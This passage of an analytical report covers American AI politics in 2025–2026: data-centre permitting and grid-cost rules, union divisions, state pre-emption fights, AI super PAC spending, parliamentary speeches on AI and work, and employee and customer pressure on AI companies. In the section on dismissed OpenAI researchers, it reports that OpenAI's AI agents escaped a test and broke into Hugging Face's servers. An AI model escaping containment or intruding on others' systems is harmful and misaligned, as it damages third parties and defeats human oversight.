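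Public anger probably influenced these efforts, since local disputes had been spreading for a year and both parties wanted to be seen holding down electricity bills. The elections may also have hurried the Act through, because Republican leaders wanted to pass it before Democrats took control of Congress in the new year. Most House Democrats voted against it, but 46 voted in favour. Democrats who had campaigned on making data centres pay had to decide whether the cost rules were worth the accompanying changes to environmental law.

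### Faster reviews and less time to sue

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider a project's likely effects and hear from the public before they approve it. Reviews often take five years or more. The new Act sets tighter deadlines and exempts projects with only limited federal involvement, according to *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News. It also changes other federal laws, including those that protect endangered species and historic sites.

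Opponents of a project must now generally challenge its approval in court within 150 days. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) gives the previous limit as five years, though time limits differed from one law to another. The change matters more to residents than to companies, because a residents' group may need months to learn of an approval, raise money and find a lawyer, while a company building a data centre already has lawyers. The House Democratic leaders exaggerated when they said that the Act "eliminates judicial review", since people can still sue, although the Act restricts some kinds of litigation.

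Many data centres stand on private land and need little federal approval, so the Act's largest effect on them may be indirect. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls power the biggest obstacle to building AI infrastructure. Faster approval of power lines, gas pipelines and power plants would reduce that obstacle. Heatmap therefore rejects both some supporters' claim that the Act does nothing for data centres and the view that it is an unqualified gift to them.

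### Who pays for the grid

Utilities can spread the cost of new lines for a data centre across all their customers, but the Act limits this. A data centre that draws more than 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 average American homes, must pay for the grid upgrades it requires, according to Boudreaux (2026), in *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*. Utilities must also charge data centres more for transmission, which carries power over long distances, and use the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges.

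The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that the transmission rules could raise $55 billion, $35 billion more than data centres might otherwise pay (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026, *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*). The office of Martin Heinrich, one of the Act's sponsors, says the money would be raised over ten years. The extra $35 billion would then average $3.5 billion a year, or about $10 for each American. Companies spent $6.5 billion on building data centres in July 2026 alone, so the transmission charge by itself is unlikely to stop many projects.

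Grid Strategies published its estimate before the Senate amended the bill. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, said the amendment removed a rule protecting people in one state from the costs of data centres in another. Electricity networks cross state borders, and customers in several states may share the cost of one power line. The final Act could therefore save some households less than its supporters expected.

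Another risk is that a utility builds lines for a data centre that later closes or never opens. Evergreen Action, which supported the Act, says the Act prevents families from paying in such cases. Goggin and colleagues describe a "Ratepayer Protection Floor" more cautiously, as a set of policies that states could adopt. How well the Act protects households may therefore depend on which state they live in.

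Federal regulators also have to put the rules into practice. McCarthy (2026) says in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the main question for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is which of its many new tasks to do first. A charge written into law is much firmer than March's voluntary pledge, but it won't lower anyone's bill until utilities begin to collect it.

### Can a town still say no?

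Opponents warned that the Act would take power away from local communities. The campaign website No Dirty Data Center Deal said it would "destroy core protections", including those for local autonomy, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said it "strips away power from communities and Tribes". *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA* (Camacho, 2026) reported that legal scholars also objected to its provisions on data centres and community input. Some of the campaign language was tactical. Heatmap cites a leaked transcript in which opponents planned, within hours of the bill's release, to link it to data centres.

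These warnings conflate several kinds of local power, the best known of which is a town's power to refuse permission to build. The Associated Press and Boudreaux describe limits on reviews and lawsuits, but neither mentions a clause that cancels local zoning decisions or moratoriums. The Act also creates a programme to give local governments technical advice about data centres, which Evergreen Action says will help communities assess proposals "before they say yes". That advice would be of little use if towns could not refuse a proposal. The November bans therefore seem to survive the Act, although companies may search its several hundred pages for grounds to challenge them.

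Residents lose some influence over federal decisions if an agency no longer has to review a project under NEPA, because they lose the right to comment that came with the review. Tribal nations raised a similar objection. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democratic senator from Nevada, voted against the bill because she thought it ignored tribes' views and changed the historic preservation law in ways they did not support.

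States lose some of their power over transmission lines. Developers have needed approval from every state a line crosses, which helps explain why some lines have taken up to 17 years to permit. The Act expands federal authority over interstate lines, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). DiGangi's *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* (2026) reports that regulators gain more power against states and others that block lines. This loss of state power is the best-supported part of the critics' case. The change also has benefits that many critics want, because wind and solar farms need long lines to reach cities.

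Companies could get around hostile towns by building on federal land, where councils usually have less control. Two Oregon senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, held up the Senate's work on the permitting bill while trying to keep data centres off public lands, according to Groetzinger (2026), in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*. The Senate passed the bill the next day.

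### Why the unions disagreed

The residents who led these campaigns could not count on organised labour, because data centres provide work for some union members while the AI they run threatens the jobs of others. In June 2026, private spending on non-residential construction, excluding data centres, was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for all the growth in non-residential construction spending in July. IBEW Local 26, a branch of the electricians' union in Northern Virginia, gained so much work that it took on hundreds of apprentices.

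Building-trades unions have therefore opposed moratoriums. In March their national federation announced a partnership with the AI company OpenAI to train construction workers, and in April it announced a labour agreement for a data-centre campus in Michigan. Tyler Turner, president of a union that represents office workers, argued instead that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology the centres make possible.

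Not every union outside construction agreed with Turner. The American Federation of Teachers has a training partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its president, Randi Weingarten, said the union did not support a national moratorium. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has been reluctant to join the opposition to local data centres. The Associated Press reports that it supported the Act, along with other unions and industry groups.

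Companies need electricians to build data centres, and electricians have used this leverage to get steady work. But their contracts offer nothing to office workers who lose their jobs because of AI, and who usually belong to different unions. The Pacific dockworkers' agreement of 1960, by contrast, compensated the members whose work machines would reduce. Construction unions will also lose some of their leverage when the building boom ends.

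Mills Rodrigo argues that labour cannot make use of the public's opposition unless its unions agree or it overrides some of the most powerful ones. That may be true in Congress, where the AFL-CIO's support made it easier for Democrats to vote for the Act, but it is less true locally, since residents won almost every ballot measure without labour leading them.

### What the protesters won

Local voters used moratoriums to delay data centres and bans to gain something closer to control over them. These are substantial gains for people with no economic leverage over AI companies, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that democratic institutions cannot restrain such companies at all. How much these votes slow the industry depends on whether developers can find other suitable sites.

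At the national level, protesters mostly won compensation. Data centres may go ahead, but they must pay more towards the grid, and other customers should pay less. Protesters did not win a national moratorium or a ban on building on public land, and they will have less time to challenge federal approvals in court. The Act dealt with the complaint that was cheapest for the industry to settle, since companies spending billions of dollars a month on construction can afford higher electricity charges.

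A company could also address most of the other local complaints with quieter cooling equipment, lower water use and a better site. These changes would not slow the displacement of workers, because a data centre that covers its own costs and disturbs nobody can still run software that replaces office workers. The votes of November 2026 show that residents can restrict the building of AI infrastructure, but few of them were trying to restrict what companies do with it.

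## Votes and money in American AI law, 2025–2026

Residents who want to stop a data centre need to win over only a council or a few hundred neighbours. National law is harder to influence, and AI companies and their investors can spend tens of millions of dollars on the elections that decide who writes it. Most Americans say they are worried about AI. Whether this leads to legislation depends partly on how far American governments follow public opinion when richer people want something else.

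### Do the rich get their way?

The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, their stand-in for economic elites. They also recorded where 43 powerful interest groups stood and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

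The views of average citizens, elites and interest groups each predicted what the government did when taken separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one calculation, the effect of average citizens' views fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of elites' views fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured.

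The critics pointed out that the two income groups usually agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the same proposals. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, noted that the original calculation explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

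Gilens and Page replied that counting majorities discards information, since a proposal with 49% support in one group and 51% in the other counts as a disagreement. They also argued that people who win only when the rich agree with them have little influence of their own. Their point about influence is fair, but the critics' figures rule out the popular reading that ordinary Americans never get what they want.

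Neither side measured the people who own AI companies. The 90th-percentile household income was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, closer to the salary of a senior manager whom AI might replace than to the fortune of a technology investor. The interest groups are a better comparison for these owners, and they had a substantial effect of their own (0.56).

Gilens and Page also found, more usefully for AI law, that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. A proposal can fail at many stages of American government, so people trying to stop a change have an advantage over those seeking one. In the fight over state AI laws, the industry wanted the change, so its opponents had that advantage.

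### The attempt to override state laws

AI companies would rather follow one set of national rules than fifty sets of state rules, especially if the national rules are light. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215–214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision.

The Senate was less hostile to pre-emption than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led the campaign for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, failed. Blackburn feared that even a shorter ban would override state laws protecting children online and musicians' voices. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also objected. Because they had their own powers to defend, the opposition was stronger within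 the Republican Party than public concern alone might have made it. The news site NOTUS reports that a second attempt in Congress that year also failed because members of both parties opposed it.

The White House then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor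 the commission has the power to cancel a state's law.

Butler may well be right, but a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before any judge rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. In May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires giving people notice, and Butler's group complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, because Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it and the legislature had already delayed it.

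### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. Breaking the safety rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

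Under the draft, states would lose laws on how models are developed but could still regulate how they are used. A state could still forbid employers to dismiss people based on a chatbot's output. California would lose a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which matters to the writers and actors whose unions could not win payment for AI training. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would enforce national standards instead.

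AI safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn federal law from a floor under state laws into a ceiling on them. His group had already begun advertising in Trahan's state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little in return for what it took from the states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) also lists labour unions and consumer advocates among the critics, and reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

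In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, says the bill centres on audits and transparency reports for the most advanced developers. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules for businesses that use AI.

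On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption". Suppose federal law gave a company 15 days to report a dangerous incident and New York gave it 72 hours. Ordinary pre-emption would override New York's deadline. A floor would keep that deadline because it is stricter, but would override a state deadline of 30 days. A judge would have to decide harder cases, such as a state law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another.

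By early December 2026 no Act of Congress had broadly overridden the states' AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts the Senate vote and a fight in Connecticut as defeats for the tech companies. But the industry has made some progress in eighteen months of trying, because the remaining argument in Congress is about what kind of pre-emption to enact.

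### What California and New York gave up

Blocking federal pre-emption preserves only the laws that states have managed to pass. California and New York passed the two best-known laws on advanced AI, and both laws lost important provisions along the way.

| State | Earlier version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (2024) required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and let the state sue over serious harm | SB 53 (September 2025) requires developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers |
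| New York | The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | The version agreed in December 2025 has no such ban, and fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, calling it too broad and likely to stifle innovation. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, returned a year later with SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 kept the outside audits, but the legislature removed them before the final vote. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act only after lawmakers accepted amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The Act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

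Industry lobbying and governors' fear of driving companies away both contributed to these changes. In New York, the more serious loss was probably the ban on releasing dangerous models, since for a company with billions in revenue, a large fine matters less than it seems. The remaining provisions are legally binding, unlike a voluntary pledge, but they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Both laws are about catastrophes, and neither limits the replacement of workers.

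### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a campaign committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

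Industry money therefore backed both sides of the contest, rather than simply opposing public opinion. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites figures showing that by late June groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million. Much of the safety groups' money came from the AI company Anthropic and its staff. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a nonprofit linked to Public First. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) shows that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in the second quarter. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on condition that it not spend them on elections. Such gifts can still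 free other donors' money for campaigns.

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and estimates of the other side's spending in support of Bores range from about $13 million to $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote.

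The result was a doubtful victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Lasher, also campaigned for AI regulation. On election night he told both camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not, according to an article republished by Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. The race is also weak evidence of the effect of campaign spending, because Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York.

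Elsewhere, most of the networks' candidates won. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu reports that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, with one defeat and two results still to come. Public First's candidates had all won except Bores. A super PAC can produce such a record by picking people who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

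After the primaries AI donors mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives the results of the competitive races that attracted AI money. The main ones were:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
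| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, House | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Marques lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, House | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary; $612,000 against her from a group favouring regulation | Buckhout lost |
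| Colorado, House | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Ricketts won |

Stan puts the South Carolina figure higher, at $4.8 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have hurt her. But every candidate in the table whom AI money supported was a Republican, and 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans, so they might have lost anyway.

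Donors may care more about frightening politicians than about winning a particular seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly meant to signal that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input can expect a well-funded opponent. Such a threat can work even if the donor spends nothing. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a spending tracker, listed two Meta committees with $65 million they had not yet spent. The threat weakens if the targets keep winning, or if their replacements hold the same views. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

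### Why wide concern can have little effect

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. An NBC News poll in March, which Rogelberg cites, found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, though it had risen faster than any other.

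This gap helps explain how a minority can prevail. Imagine a district with 100,000 voters, of whom 64,000 want AI to slow down and 8,000 want it to speed up. If 1% of each group would change their vote over AI, a politician who supports a slowdown gains 640 votes and loses 80, a net gain of 560. An industry campaign that takes 1,000 votes from the politician would outweigh that gain, and its advertisements need not mention AI. If opinions of AI stayed the same but 3% of each group would change their vote over it, the net gain would be 1,680 and the same campaign would fail.

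AI seems to be becoming more important to voters. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) observes that the industry's own spending made AI a more visible issue. But *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign. AI does not have to compete with other issues when people can vote on one subject by itself, as in the data-centre measures. A resident can vote to stop a data centre without giving up, say, lower taxes.

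Party leaders have moved closer to public opinion, at least in their statements. In September Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for "decisive action" to slow AI development, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). He pointed out that AI companies' own chief executives had acknowledged the need to slow down, which made his position safer to take. The same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause advanced development. Congress has not passed it. A lasting ban would be in the highest of the four grades of constraint, and it would have to pass every stage at which pre-emption failed.

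### What 33 parliaments talk about

The neglect of displaced workers in American politics might be peculiar to the United States, where campaigns are unusually expensive. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines how legislators in 33 countries, including the United States, talk about AI and work. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for AI-related terms in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might be relevant. A language model classified 5,317 of these as connecting AI with work, without being given the speaker's party. On a sample of 538 speeches, its classifications of relevance matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

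The model also recorded what speakers wanted governments to do. Chueri and Törnberg sorted the answers into four categories, and a speech could count towards more than one.

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, a say for workers, moratoriums, robot taxes | 21.8% |
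| Training | Retraining, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

As Chueri and Törnberg expected, politicians talk about regulation and investment more often than about compensating the losers. Earlier research on automation had implied that compensation would be the main subject of argument. In the cases from the docks to Oman, organised groups won compensation more often than anything else, but legislators hardly mention it. One possible reason is that AI has not yet put a large, recognisable group of people out of work, so nobody is demanding payment for lost jobs. If so, compensation may become a bigger subject once the losses are visible, but by then the workers will have less leverage.

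Parties disagree mainly about whether AI threatens workers at all. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described it as a threat. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right speeches described it as an opportunity 80–86% of the time. The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier studies found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for such parties. Social democrats, traditionally the parties of organised labour, mentioned threats and opportunities about equally and leaned towards promoting AI. Parties in government were also more enthusiastic about AI than parties in opposition.

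Even the talk of regulation is often about something other than lost jobs. In an exploratory breakdown of that talk, the largest topic was copyright and protection for the media and creative work, at 36.1%. Protection against displacement made up 27.2%, or about 6% of all the responses speakers proposed. Writers, musicians and publishers have organisations that can lobby for them, while people who may lose office jobs in five years mostly do not.

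Speeches are an incomplete measure of policy, because a parliament can pass a generous unemployment scheme without mentioning AI. Speeches about AI and work are also still rare. Multiplying Chueri and Törnberg's figures for AI speeches by the share that concerned work gives about one speech in 520 in 2023 and one in 175 in early 2026. They note that surveys find public support for slowing or regulating technological change, but those surveys cover different countries and years, so the results don't show how far parliaments have fallen behind their voters.

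## Appeals to conscience at AI companies

Employees and customers of AI companies can appeal to the companies directly, without waiting for Congress. In the campaign against slavery, changing the minds of the powerful achieved less than winning over the public. AI companies might be more receptive than the powerful were then, since several of the companies' leaders say openly that the technology is dangerous.

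### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. When its employees found out in early 2018, several thousand of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stating that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned.

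The employees had leverage because few people could do advanced AI work and rival companies were eager to hire them. The contract mattered much less to Google than these employees did. The company told staff it was worth $9 million, less than 0.01% of a year's revenue, though internal emails suggested it might grow to $250 million. In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published AI principles, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

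That October Google withdrew from bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required and might well have lost, so it may have sacrificed less than the contract's value suggests.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. The pledge had lasted more than six years, but it was only a delay because Google had always been free to drop it.

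Later protests at Google were less successful. In April 2024 the company dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a $1.2 billion cloud contract that it and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. The case is not strictly comparable to the Maven letter, because the sit-ins involved far fewer people and disrupted offices. Google also had much more money at stake.

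### The ChatGPT boycott

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, in effect replacing Anthropic, which had refused the government's terms on ethical grounds. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions and delete ChatGPT. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, the campaign argued that OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety.

Customers could hurt OpenAI because they could easily switch. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, became the most popular iPhone app the next day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sensor Tower, a market research firm, found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often on 28 February than the day before (Business Today, *OpenAI's Pentagon AI deal triggers 295% surge in ChatGPT uninstalls*, 2026). That is almost four times as many uninstalls, but we can't tell how many users OpenAI lost without the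 previous day's number.

QuitGPT's own totals are also a poor count of lost users. In March it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, including anyone who shared a boycott message or registered on its website. By June it claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The marketing site ContentGrip reported in *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide. If everyone who pledged had been a daily mobile user and had left for good, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3% of these users.

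Many of the 700,000 would have left anyway. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports that card payments by 174 million consumers show the biggest AI providers keeping fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. Even if all 700,000 had been paying subscribers, more than 350,000 would normally have cancelled within that time. Since so few Americans pay for AI, most people who deleted the app were probably not paying for a subscription.

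OpenAI nevertheless responded quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "we shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, as eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* recounts. He did not offer to give up the deal. A surveillance ban in the contract would be a binding term of use, but only OpenAI and the government could enforce it, and the boycotters could not check whether they did.

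The speed of the response suggests that Altman was worried about OpenAI's reputation, since he could not yet have known how many customers would stay away. The episode also makes Anthropic's motives harder to judge. Anthropic lost government work and exposed itself to retaliation by refusing, which suggests conviction, but the refusal also brought in a great many new users.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

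In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes its statement that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

This appeal to the powerful was unusual because many of them signed it. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the petition and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed it. The wording made it easy to sign, because asking for the option of slowing down committed nobody to doing so.

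Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would use the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

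No law required this, and nobody had publicly threatened Anthropic with a strike or boycott if it went ahead. But some people inside the company were uneasy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was growing dangerously fast. The article appeared only six days before Amodei's announcement. Training had been due to start in November, so the decision may well have been made before the article appeared, although managers would probably have known how their staff felt.

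Amodei called Anthropic's six-week hold on its training run "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the hold would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median delay of only two to three days, and thinks the model slightly underestimates it. The estimate is low largely because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold.

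The two assessments are compatible, because a company can give up a good part of its lead without making anyone much safer. Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between competitors, and Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive.

Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to develop better ones. Lifland expects this promise to matter more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Four more weeks would have some value to office workers but would do little to protect their jobs. Amodei wants a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the same milestones by about two months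 and by three and a half to five months.

Critics were unimpressed by the offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway, which outsiders cannot easily check. Another commenter replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which is a real sacrifice, but added that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to safety problems of its own. If so, Anthropic was giving up less of its lead than it would have in a normal year.

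Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The report does not explain the rise, which may have been unrelated to the announcement.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees who press a company about safety can also lose their jobs, though in the best-known recent case the company denies that this was why. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Two OpenAI researchers who worked on the investigation, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs around the end of September, as did Jasmine Wang, who helped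 run OpenAI's work on proving that its systems were safe.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had committed a "breach of trust" by breaking clear rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026)).

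The researchers' accounts are more detailed. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had done it. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the executive had given her access for recruiting, that she later asked IT to remove it, and that she reported the accidental click within minutes. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking to the press.

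The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons for guarding information, and OpenAI may be unable to describe a leak without making it worse. But its silence prevents the researchers from answering the charge. Their former colleagues will draw their own conclusions, and Korbak and colleagues report that some are already afraid to speak up.

In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, as Altman had publicly promised on 12 September, to keep its most advanced models open to monitoring, and to set clear rules for staff who work with outside experts. They did not ask for their jobs back. They could no longer withhold their work, so they had to rely on OpenAI's oversight committees, publicity and the people still there. OpenAI responded by defending the dismissals.

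Support for slowing AI development did not protect them. The letter credits Wang with coining "pacing" as a term for it, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition that used the term. Signing a petition that the chief scientist has also signed is much safer than defending a colleague whom the company accuses of misconduct.

### The Vatican and other outside appeals

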